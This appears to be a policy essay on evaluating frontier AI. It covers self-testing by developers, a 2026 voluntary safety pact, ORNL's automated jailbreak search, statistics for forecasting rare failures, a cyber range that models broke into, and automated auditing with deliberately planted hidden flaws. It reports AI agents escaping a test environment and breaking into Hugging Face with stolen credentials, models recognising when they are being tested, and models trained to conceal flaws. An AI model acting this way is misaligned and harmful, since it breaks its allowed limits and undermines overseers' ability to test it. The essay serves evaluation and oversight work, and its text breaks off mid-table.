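A developer has the weights, the training data and every intermediate version of its model, and its engineers know what they changed recently. It can test the model during training, without safeguards, and fix faults before customers use it. Outside evaluators usually start near the end of development. President Trump made a simpler version of this argument in September 2026, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

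The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows how unequal the positions are. A system card is the testing report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's staff tested the model for help with weapons, cyberattack skills and the ability to work autonomously. They used other AI models to search for bad behaviour in many simulated situations, and they examined what happened inside the model as it answered.

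Apollo received an early version in late January, less than two weeks before release. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much without new experiments, which would take too long, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic had the same difficulty with evaluation awareness but had far more time and better tools for studying it.

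The same card also shows the weakness of self-testing. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used the model to help debug the software used to evaluate it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit this. The public knows about that risk only because Anthropic chose to describe it. Not every developer would do so, and Brundage and colleagues found that system cards differ widely in how much information they contain.

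Developers sometimes act on their own findings. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

OpenAI's record earlier in 2026 was worse. In July it revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were looking for information for a task. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months earlier and that executives had pressed for faster testing. Full access and plenty of computing power would not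 have prevented that failure, because the staff who raised concerns did not control the schedule. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX, for which regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

### The September 2026 pact

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, an independent external auditor to assess those controls, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

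The pact is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). House Speaker Mike Johnson referred to "consequences" for companies that fall short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcement.

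The government's plans for monitoring the pact have emerged slowly. Trump first suggested a committee of about ten people. In October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the pact. Another member, the defence official Emil Michael, will build a system for companies to report breaches and similar incidents. In early November the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News.

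The first dates came on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal safety team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for introducing its controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

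Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Even this pact asks for an outside auditor rather than leaving everything to the developers. But the company hires the auditor, and the auditor's report goes to the company's board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Avani Desai's firm sells accredited assessments of AI and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is still a good one. Without a common standard, six auditors could approve six different sets of controls, and a regulator would have little basis for comparing them.

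### The argument against approval by test

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, doubt that better evaluators would solve the problem. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they argue that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Applied to a regulator's decision, the argument runs like this:

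1. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous. It cannot show that the model is unable to do it, because a better prompt, better tools or further training might bring the ability out.
2. A regulator that approves a powerful model because of its test results needs to know what the model cannot or will not do.
3. More tests, or tests by a more trustworthy evaluator, may reveal more dangers but do not supply that knowledge.
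4. Therefore, with present methods, test results cannot by themselves justify approval.

Barnett and Thiergart still consider tests valuable, but not as the main way of ensuring that AI is safe. On that view other tools are needed, usually limits on what companies may build or deploy, mandatory incident reports and legal liability. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, called for "robust legal liability" and regulation in response to the September pact. He objected to the incentives of companies in a race, and someone could agree with him and still think the tests are good.

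These tools require less knowledge of the model. A utility can keep a model away from its switches without knowing everything the model might do with them. Incident reports cover events that have already happened, such as the Super Intelligence Force's first case, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Liability makes the developer, which knows the most about the model, pay for a bad guess. But liability is less certain than it sounds. Anthropic told prospective investors that it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots. The plaintiffs in a California class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying that its agents acted autonomously.

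The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Regulators approve medicines and reactors without proof that nothing will go wrong, because they ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For the utility's alarm summaries, a few thousand realistic tests can give a usable error rate, and operators can return to the old display if the model performs poorly. The premise is much more convincing for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because a single ability that the tests missed could be enough to cause a disaster.

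The alternatives also depend on testing. Tests can help determine where to set a limit, and a court deciding liability will want to know whether the developer tested its model properly. Liability is also limited because no company can fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The argument therefore gives a regulator good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but less reason to do without tests.

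### The OpenAI dismissals

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

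Korbak said the company's stated reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR" was part of the job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged it to keep its promise to allow outside monitors inside the company.

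The public evidence does not settle who is right. It also does not show that OpenAI obstructed METR's investigation, since the report came out more than a month before the dismissals became public. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff share, particularly after a security breach, but the same controls can keep an evaluator from learning something important.

The episode does show that an outside evaluator needs many kinds of consent. The developer decides whether to invite the evaluator, which documents to hand over and, in some cases, whether the evaluator may publish. The evaluator also needs employees who will explain what the documents leave out. If those employees are unsure what they may say, they will probably say less, even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is correct. A contract could help by naming the staff who may speak freely to the evaluator and the few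 subjects that are off limits.

A government laboratory that tests models under a voluntary agreement is in much the same position. A court, however, can order a company to produce documents and witnesses, though usually only after something has gone wrong.

### Where the four views disagree

| | Government laboratories | Private evaluators | Developers' own testing | Caution about testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
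| Computing | Public supercomputers are an advantage, especially for secret tests | Specialist staff and access matter more | Developers already have the most | More computing can find more faults but cannot show that none remain |
| AI examiners | Probably necessary to check models at scale | Useful for routine checks, with experts choosing the criteria | Already part of the work | One more system that somebody has to check |
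| Meaning of results | Technical evidence for a regulator's decision | Depends on the level of assurance | Grounds for the company's own decision to release | Can reveal a danger but cannot establish safety |
| Neutrality | Comes from having no product to sell | Needs licences, disclosure and supervision | Reputation and board review should keep the company honest | A neutral evaluator still has inadequate tests |
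| Access | By agreement, unless Congress requires it | By contract, and deeper for a stronger audit | Complete | Rules should protect people even where access is poor |

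## Whether large-scale computing finds the faults that matter

Supporters of the national laboratories often point to their supercomputers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's AI security centre, CAISER, runs its Photon program on one of them, Frontier. *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale* (Jamison, 2026) reported Photon's introduction in March 2026. The program searches for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and it can try more in an hour than a human red team could write in months.

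### How Photon searches

ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* describes a cycle:

1. Photon takes known attacks from a catalogue of published research and runs them against the target model.
2. It measures how far each attack degrades the model's performance. ORNL does not define the measure, but an obvious one is the share of forbidden requests that the model answers.
3. It varies the settings of the attacks that worked best, and also tries settings far from any it has used. A setting might be the length of the prompt.
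4. Workers, each running its own attacks on a different part of the machine, share their results as they go, so that a success in one place changes what the others try next.
5. The cycle ends when the model's performance degrades no further.

Starting from published attacks makes sense, because any model on sale should withstand them. But it also limits what Photon is likely to find, because the program, as far as ORNL has described it, varies and combines existing attacks. In February 2026 UK AISI published a new automated technique that works against the best-defended systems. An evaluator using a catalogue compiled in January would not have had that technique to test, however many prompts they ran.

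The stopping rule needs care too, because results can level off either when the model has no more faults of that kind or when the search is stuck near the ones it found first.

### The optimiser underneath

ORNL built Photon from DeepHyper, a program that searches for settings that make a neural network more accurate, such as how many neurons it has. These settings are chosen before training, and each trial can take minutes or hours, so nobody can try every combination. An attacker with many possible settings to choose from has much the same problem. Photon searches for the settings that make a model fail.

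Egelé, Balaprakash and colleagues (2022), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Bayesian Optimization for Large Scale Hyperparameter Optimization*, explain the method. After each trial, the program updates a surrogate model, a small statistical model that predicts how well untried settings would work. For any setting *x* it gives a best guess, μ(*x*), and a measure of its uncertainty, σ(*x*). An acquisition rule then decides what to try next. DeepHyper uses the upper confidence bound:

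UCB(*x*) = μ(*x*) + κ · σ(*x*)

The program tries the setting with the highest score. The number κ controls the balance between exploitation (returning to what has worked) and exploration (trying what it knows little about). Suppose the surrogate has made predictions for two settings of an attack:

| Setting | Predicted success rate, μ | Uncertainty, σ | Score with κ = 0.5 | Score with κ = 1.96 |
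|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2 points | 31.0 | 33.9 |
| B | 20% | 10 points | 25.0 | 39.6 |

A worker with a low κ chooses A, which is probably better, while a worker with a high κ chooses B, which might be much better. If B then succeeds 14% of the time, the surrogate lowers its predictions for B and similar settings, and the search moves elsewhere. If B succeeds 45% of the time, the other workers start trying settings like it.

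In the usual design, a single manager runs the surrogate and assigns trials to all the workers. Egelé's team tried this with 1,920 workers, each with one graphics processor (GPU), and the manager fell so far behind that more than three-quarters of the computing time was wasted. In their decentralised design, each worker runs its own surrogate and reads all the workers' results from a shared store. Each also draws its own κ at random, so some workers explore while others exploit. With the same number of GPUs, the decentralised search completed 29,222 trials, compared with 6,055 for the centralised one.

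Their results also give an idea of how much extra hardware helps. The task was to tune a network to predict, with as little error as possible, how cancer cells respond to pairs of drugs.

| Search method | Lowest error with 40 GPUs | Lowest error with 1,920 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 0.185 | 0.096 |
| One manager | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Decentralised | 0.085 | 0.079 |

The decentralised search did better with 40 GPUs than random search did with 1,920. Running the decentralised search on 48 times as much hardware made it faster but lowered its error only slightly. Egelé and colleagues did not repeat the runs and call the comparison of quality inconclusive. A language model's weaknesses also may not resemble a cancer network's settings. If they do resemble each other, a well-guided search on a modest cluster would find most of what the same search finds on a supercomputer.

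### Two published figures and several missing ones

ORNL reports that Photon can run 60,000 attack prompts an hour on Frontier and keeps utilisation above 95% across 1,920 GPUs.

The two figures may not come from the same run. If they did, each GPU would handle about 31 prompts an hour, or one every two minutes. That is slow unless the target model is very large or its answers are very long.

The utilisation figure may not come from Photon. Egelé and colleagues reported "above 95%" for 1,920 GPUs in nearly the same words, but they were tuning the cancer network on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. An ordinary job on Polaris could use at most 1,920 GPUs. That number is an odd choice for Frontier, where, according to ORNL slides, a climate model ran on 49,152 GPUs, 25 times as many. ORNL may have repeated the test on Frontier at the same size, or it may have carried the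 figure over from the earlier work.

Utilisation measures how busy the machines are, not what faults the search finds. Egelé and colleagues warn that a search can keep its utilisation high by choosing trials that take longer.

ORNL has not reported which models Photon tested, how often its attacks succeeded or how many distinct faults it found. It does not appear to have published a technical paper on Photon either. It compares Photon only with human red teams, which it suggests could need years to get similar results. This comparison is weak because evaluators have used scripts to run attacks for some time. A better one would give Photon and a random search the same target and catalogue, run the random search on one rented server, and count the distinct faults each finds.

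### What a day of testing proves

At 60,000 prompts an hour, Photon could run 1.44 million in a day. Assume these were a random sample of how people use the model, and the model handled every one correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that the model fails at most about twice in a million uses.

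People send the most popular models billions of prompts a day, and at two failures in a million, every billion prompts would still produce about 2,000 failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a model that fails once in a million queries and receives a million a day will fail about once a day on average. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a billion, an evaluator would need three billion correct answers, which would take Photon nearly six years.

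Most buyers need far less. The electricity utility allows at most one alarm summary in 1,000 to omit the initiating event. By the same rule, 3,000 correct summaries in a row would support that limit, and at Photon's rate, 3,000 answers would take three minutes. Finding 3,000 separate alarm floods is harder. The 6,000 summaries in the utility's test plan come from only 600 scenarios, each run ten times. If the model's errors cluster in a few scenarios, the repeats add little, and the bound is closer to one in 200. Staff also chose the scenarios to cover known hazards, so they are not a random sample of the control room's work. Running each scenario 10,000 times on a supercomputer would not fix either problem.

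Photon's optimiser moves towards prompts that work, so its prompts are not a random sample. If 5% of them succeed, that figure mostly reflects how well the optimiser did. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation". A repeatable success still proves that a fault exists, but nobody can turn a long search with no success into a failure rate.

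The failure rate in ordinary use is also the wrong figure for deliberate misuse, because attackers search for failures too. A regulator would learn more from the number of attempts an attacker needs. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) presents a way to predict this from a small test. The method assumes that some requests get past the safeguards more easily than others, and fits a standard curve, the beta distribution, to the variation. The share of requests still blocked after *N* attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α is estimated from the test data. If α is 0.5, making 100 times as many attempts cuts that share by a factor of ten. If α is 0.1, it cuts the share by only about a third. An attack that succeeds less often on the first try can therefore overtake a stronger one after many tries. Photon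 must already record the data for such a curve, and ORNL could publish the curve without revealing any prompts.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A model that refuses a dangerous request 1,000 times may still answer it on the next try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, predict such failures before any test has produced them. They estimate the probability that each test query will draw out the bad behaviour, even when it is tiny, and then look at how the highest probability in the sample rises as the sample grows.

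The method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Let *p*(*n*) be the success probability of the worst query expected among *n* queries. Jones and colleagues assume that −log *p*(*n*) shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten worst queries in the test and extrapolate to larger *n*.

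Suppose the worst query among 100 works once in a million tries, and the worst among 1,000 works once in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, the probability has gone from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast assumes that it keeps doing so:

| Number of queries | Exponent | How often the worst query works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −6 | Once in 1,000,000 tries |
| 1,000 (tested) | −4 | Once in 10,000 |
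| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | Once in about 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | Once in about 60 |

An ordinary test of those 1,000 queries, with one answer to each, would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues checked the method on Claude models from 2024, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, 72% did. Some of the other forecasts missed very badly, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is. This happened about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

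These results depend on strong assumptions. The test queries must come from the same population as the queries people will send later, and users must not adapt to the model's answers. A determined attacker breaks both conditions. The pattern must also hold for far more queries than were tested. Jones and colleagues tested it over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They expect the method to work at that scale but did not have enough computing power to check.

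They see search and forecasting as complementary. An optimiser like Photon's may find a fault so obscure that it would never come up in practice, or miss a common one because it varied the wrong things. Forecasting can also help direct a search. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between spending a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model and spending it on fewer from an expensive one. This led to the better choice 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made a large difference.

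Later methods try to measure rare failures with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues first showed that testing each request only once can miss many failures. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful response to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. Another AI graded the answers. At 10,000 answers per request, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would make a perfectly safe model appear to fail on about 63% of the requests. But the same grader found failures on only 18% of requests for the safest model, so false alarms probably do not explain most of Llama's result.

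Angell and colleagues then reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of 10 to 20 with importance sampling. They altered the model internally to make it less safe, collected harmful answers from the altered version, and counted each one according to how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. If the altered version gives an answer once in ten tries and the original would give it once in 10,000, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure rates of about one in 10,000. The method works only for an evaluator who has the model's weights.

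Eshra and colleagues' method, RareTrap, requires only a model's public interface. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It might first find the worst tenth of prompts, then search near those for the worst tenth of what remains, and repeat. If a fifth of the prompts cross the danger threshold after three such steps, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. They needed as few as 200 queries and tested two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On those two, they measured only whether the model produced excessively long answers, which cost money but rarely hurt anyone. The prompts are also strings of words picked by a formula, so they warn against reading the results as estimates of how often a failure occurs in real use.

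Two more papers from autumn 2026 aim to make better use of a fixed amount of computing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes sorting partly written answers, continuing the suspicious ones several times and using less computing on the harmless ones. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses which prompts to repeat more often when none has failed so far. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead proposes training the model so that forecasts of its worst failures are more accurate, which only the developer could do for a closed model.

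Better statistics can thus replace a lot of hardware, but they can't supply a realistic sample of queries, which the developer has in its usage records. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI already estimates failure rates by simulating realistic conversations, although the estimates become unreliable for very rare events. A representative set of those conversations might be more useful to an outside evaluator than several thousand GPUs.

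### The cost of a capability test

Testing what a model can do differs from measuring how often it fails, and it can cost very little. On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built to test whether AI models can break into a well-protected target without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest cyber range, or practice network, so far. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route that the designers had planted for a model to find.

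| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, all 12 of its runs together would cost about $2,000.

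Twelve runs are enough here because the evaluator wants to know whether the model can do the task. The arithmetic behind the 3/*n* rule also applies to successes, so 12 successes in 12 runs show with 95% confidence that the model succeeds at least 78% of the time under those conditions. Another 12,000 runs would make the figure more precise but would not change what a network's defenders should do.

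Computing was a small part of what the test required. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The models solved it the first time the institute used it, so the staff now have to build a harder one.

The staff also made a mistake that more computing would not have prevented. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence that the models can move through a network and take it over than that they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately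 in the next version.

The conditions were easier than real life in other ways. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. The network was also smaller than most companies'. But the models had no internet access, and the institute considers the result a minimum for what they can do.

More computing matters most when a model fails. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nothing, but the institute accepts that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. In earlier work, UK AISI found that raising an AI agent's computing limit increases its measured ability. A failure on a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and an evaluator who wants to report a failure should use as much computing as a serious attacker would. The institute has released a free tool, optstop, that avoids unnecessary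 runs by ending a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

### Whether the job needs an exascale machine

Photon's published figures do not support ORNL's advertised "speeds and scales impossible in conventional testing environments". Sixty thousand prompts an hour is about 17 a second, and a few well-equipped servers can produce short answers from a mid-sized model at that rate. Angell and colleagues, who work at two New York universities, generated 15.7 million answers for their repeated-sampling experiment alone. Photon would need 11 days to produce that many. Their models were small, and a much larger one would need more hardware, but still far less than all of Frontier.

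Assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU per hour, 1,920 GPUs would cost about $92,000 a day. A private evaluator could afford that for a few days before an important release, but not all year.

For many leading models, the evaluator's own hardware hardly matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their best models, so those models run on servers that the developer owns or rents. Frontier could choose the next prompt and grade the last answer. Choosing prompts takes little computing. In one simple trial, Egelé's team updated a surrogate with 10,000 data points in 0.12 seconds. Grading takes more, but an evaluator can rent the hardware for it. The test's speed would depend on how many prompts the developer accepts per minute and what it charges for them. At an assumed one cent per prompt, a day of Photon at full speed would cost $14,400. The developer could also see every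 prompt, and might block the evaluator's account for attacking its model unless they had an agreement.

A laboratory can run open-weight models on its own machines without anyone's permission. In 2026 UK AISI found that the leading open-weight models had about the same cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That makes them worth testing, particularly since a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. But a laboratory without access to closed models would be testing abilities that those models had reached months before. UK AISI cautions that its figure may not hold after the most recent jumps in closed models' abilities.

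An exascale machine can hold the largest open-weight models, test many versions at once, and save time when a developer allows only a week or two for testing before release. Twelve 15-hour runs take more than a week one after another, but less than a day in parallel if the model's servers can keep up. Classified tests need a laboratory's own closed system, but the building and the cleared staff matter more for these tests than the size of the computer.

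## Whether one AI can be trusted to examine another

An evaluator with Photon or a few rented servers can collect a million answers in a day, more than people can read, so another AI has to score many of them. That AI also makes mistakes, and it may come from the developer of the model being tested or from a rival. Present evidence supports using AI to find faults if people check its findings. However, in tests with known flaws, AI auditors have missed many of them.

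### One pass through an automated audit

Suppose the electricity utility wants to know whether someone could trick its alarm model into hiding a fault. An engineer writes a short instruction, called a seed, that asks for a test of whether the model leaves out an alarm when the text of another alarm contains an instruction to do so.

An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It writes a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) for an imaginary control room, invents 200 alarms and plants an order in one of them. Then it plays the operator. If the target model's first summary is complete, the auditor might ask for a shorter one, or move the planted order to an alarm from another substation. When the target looks up the state of a breaker, the auditor makes up the reading.

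A judge model reads the transcript, which is the full record of the conversation, and scores it against a written list of faults. The engineer reads the transcripts with the worst scores. Some will show a real fault, while others will show a mistake by the judge or a scenario that would never occur in a control room. The engineer uses these findings in the next seeds.

Anthropic advertises that testing an idea about a model this way takes "only minutes of hands-on effort". It is that quick because people don't read most of the transcripts, so if the judge gives a bad transcript a good score, probably nobody will ever see it.

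### What the current tools automate

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free program that runs this loop. Its standard scenarios test for tendencies such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Petri was a major part of UK AISI's tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

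Petri 3.0, from 2026, separates the auditor from the target so that an evaluator can change one without touching the other. An add-on called Dish runs the test with the target's real system prompt and surrounding software. Petri 3.0 also connects to Bloom, another Anthropic tool. Petri searches broadly for worrying behaviour, while Bloom generates many scenarios to measure how often and how severely a single behaviour, described by a researcher, occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four behaviours on 16 models.

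UK AISI's Inspect runs a set of tests, records what happened and applies the evaluator's chosen scoring method. Docent, from the non-profit laboratory Transluce, is used afterwards to search the transcripts. A user asks a question in ordinary English, such as where the model gave up, and an AI finds and groups the matching passages.

| Tool | Work it automates | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|
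| Inspect | Running tests, keeping records, applying scores | Writing the tests and choosing how to score them |
| Petri | Building scenarios, conversing with the target, judging transcripts | Writing seeds, reading the worst cases |
| Bloom | Generating scenarios for one behaviour and measuring its frequency and severity | Defining the behaviour, checking a sample of scores |
| Docent | Searching and grouping finished transcripts | Asking the questions and interpreting the answers |

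Anthropic has handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, partly so that others will see Petri's results as neutral. But an evaluator who runs Petri still has to choose some company's models as auditor and judge, and that choice may affect the results more than who maintains the code does.

### Testing the examiner with planted flaws

Researchers can test an AI examiner by training a model to have a known flaw and not to admit it, then checking whether the examiner finds the flaw. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by sending through bags with dummy weapons in them.

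Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that rewarded it during training, then asked four human teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. In July 2025 the company published results for an AI agent given the same task. A single investigation by the agent found the cause about 13% of the time. When a second agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

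Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 flawed models for *AuditBench*, because a single one can't show much about auditing in general. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and chose 14 flaws, including agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each flaw into the model in two ways, using either example conversations that displayed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced four models for each flaw.

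The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), and then made ten guesses about the flaw. A separate AI checked whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every target and every set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Runs in which it found the flaw |
|---|---|
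| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many fragments of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of earlier Petri tests | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

Plain text helps because a model that has learned to hide something when acting as an assistant may still reveal it when continuing a document. The helper model also matters. When the auditor had to write the fragments itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

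Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Averaged across the tools, the auditor found 51.3% of flaws in the easiest group of models, which had learned their flaws from documents and had weaker training against confessing them. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned their flaws from conversations and had stronger training against confessing them. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a company's real model would resemble.

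How much a clean audit should reassure an evaluator depends on how often the audit catches hidden flaws. Suppose an evaluator begins with a 20% suspicion that a model hides a flaw, and the audit finds nothing. If the audit catches such flaws 58% of the time, the suspicion should fall to about 10%. If it catches them only 22% of the time, the suspicion should fall to about 16%, which is hardly worth the cost of the audit.

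Repeating the same audit may not help much, because the misses are not random. Using chat alone, the auditor found a tendency to withhold information from users who might harm animals in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it found the first flaw in 37 runs and the second in 41. An evaluator would therefore do better to run several kinds of audit than to repeat one many times.

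Tools that read or alter a model's internals need its weights. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models with the stronger training against confession. The plain-text method did better without looking inside the model. However, companies usually sell access to their models through a chat format, which rules out plain text, so an outside evaluator would still need the developer's help or the weights to use this method.

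In some runs the auditor had the evidence but misread it. One planted flaw made a model drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the auditor attributed it to sycophancy. A person reading the same summaries might well do better, which is a good reason to leave the last step of the loop to a person.

AuditBench's success rates leave out false alarms. Every target had a planted flaw, and a run counted as a success if one guess in ten was right, with no penalty for the other nine. A developer would object to nine wrong accusations for each correct one, and a regulator would waste a lot of time investigating them. The experiment with the honesty adjustment shows how such errors arise, because the adjusted models often admitted to faults they did not have and the auditor followed the false leads. A better test would include models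 with no planted flaw and count how often the auditor accuses them.

Bloom comes closer to that test. Gupta and colleagues found that it reliably separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, and that its scores agreed closely with their hand labels. However, Bloom was given the behaviour to look for, which made its job easier than that of an evaluator who suspects only that something is wrong.

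Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because brief extra training leaves a concentrated trace in the model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses this trace by comparing a retrained model with the original. One of its methods isolates the main direction of change in the weights, and another exaggerates the differences between what the two models would write. This comparison would suit a vendor's product based on a published open-weight model, since the evaluator could obtain both versions. For a closed model, only the developer has the original. On the other hand, AuditBench's scores would probably rise with a better auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is no longer a strong model.

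### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge model's raw count of faults is almost always wrong, but an evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct it. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and specificity, *c*, is the share of good answers that it does not flag.

Let *p* be the true share of bad answers and *q* the share that the judge flags. The flags consist of bad answers that the judge caught and good answers that it flagged by mistake:

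*q* = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *c*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It works only if *s* + *c* is more than 1, which means the judge does better than chance.

Suppose the judge flags 6% of the utility's 6,000 alarm summaries, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The true share is then 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%.

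| | Bad summaries | Good summaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
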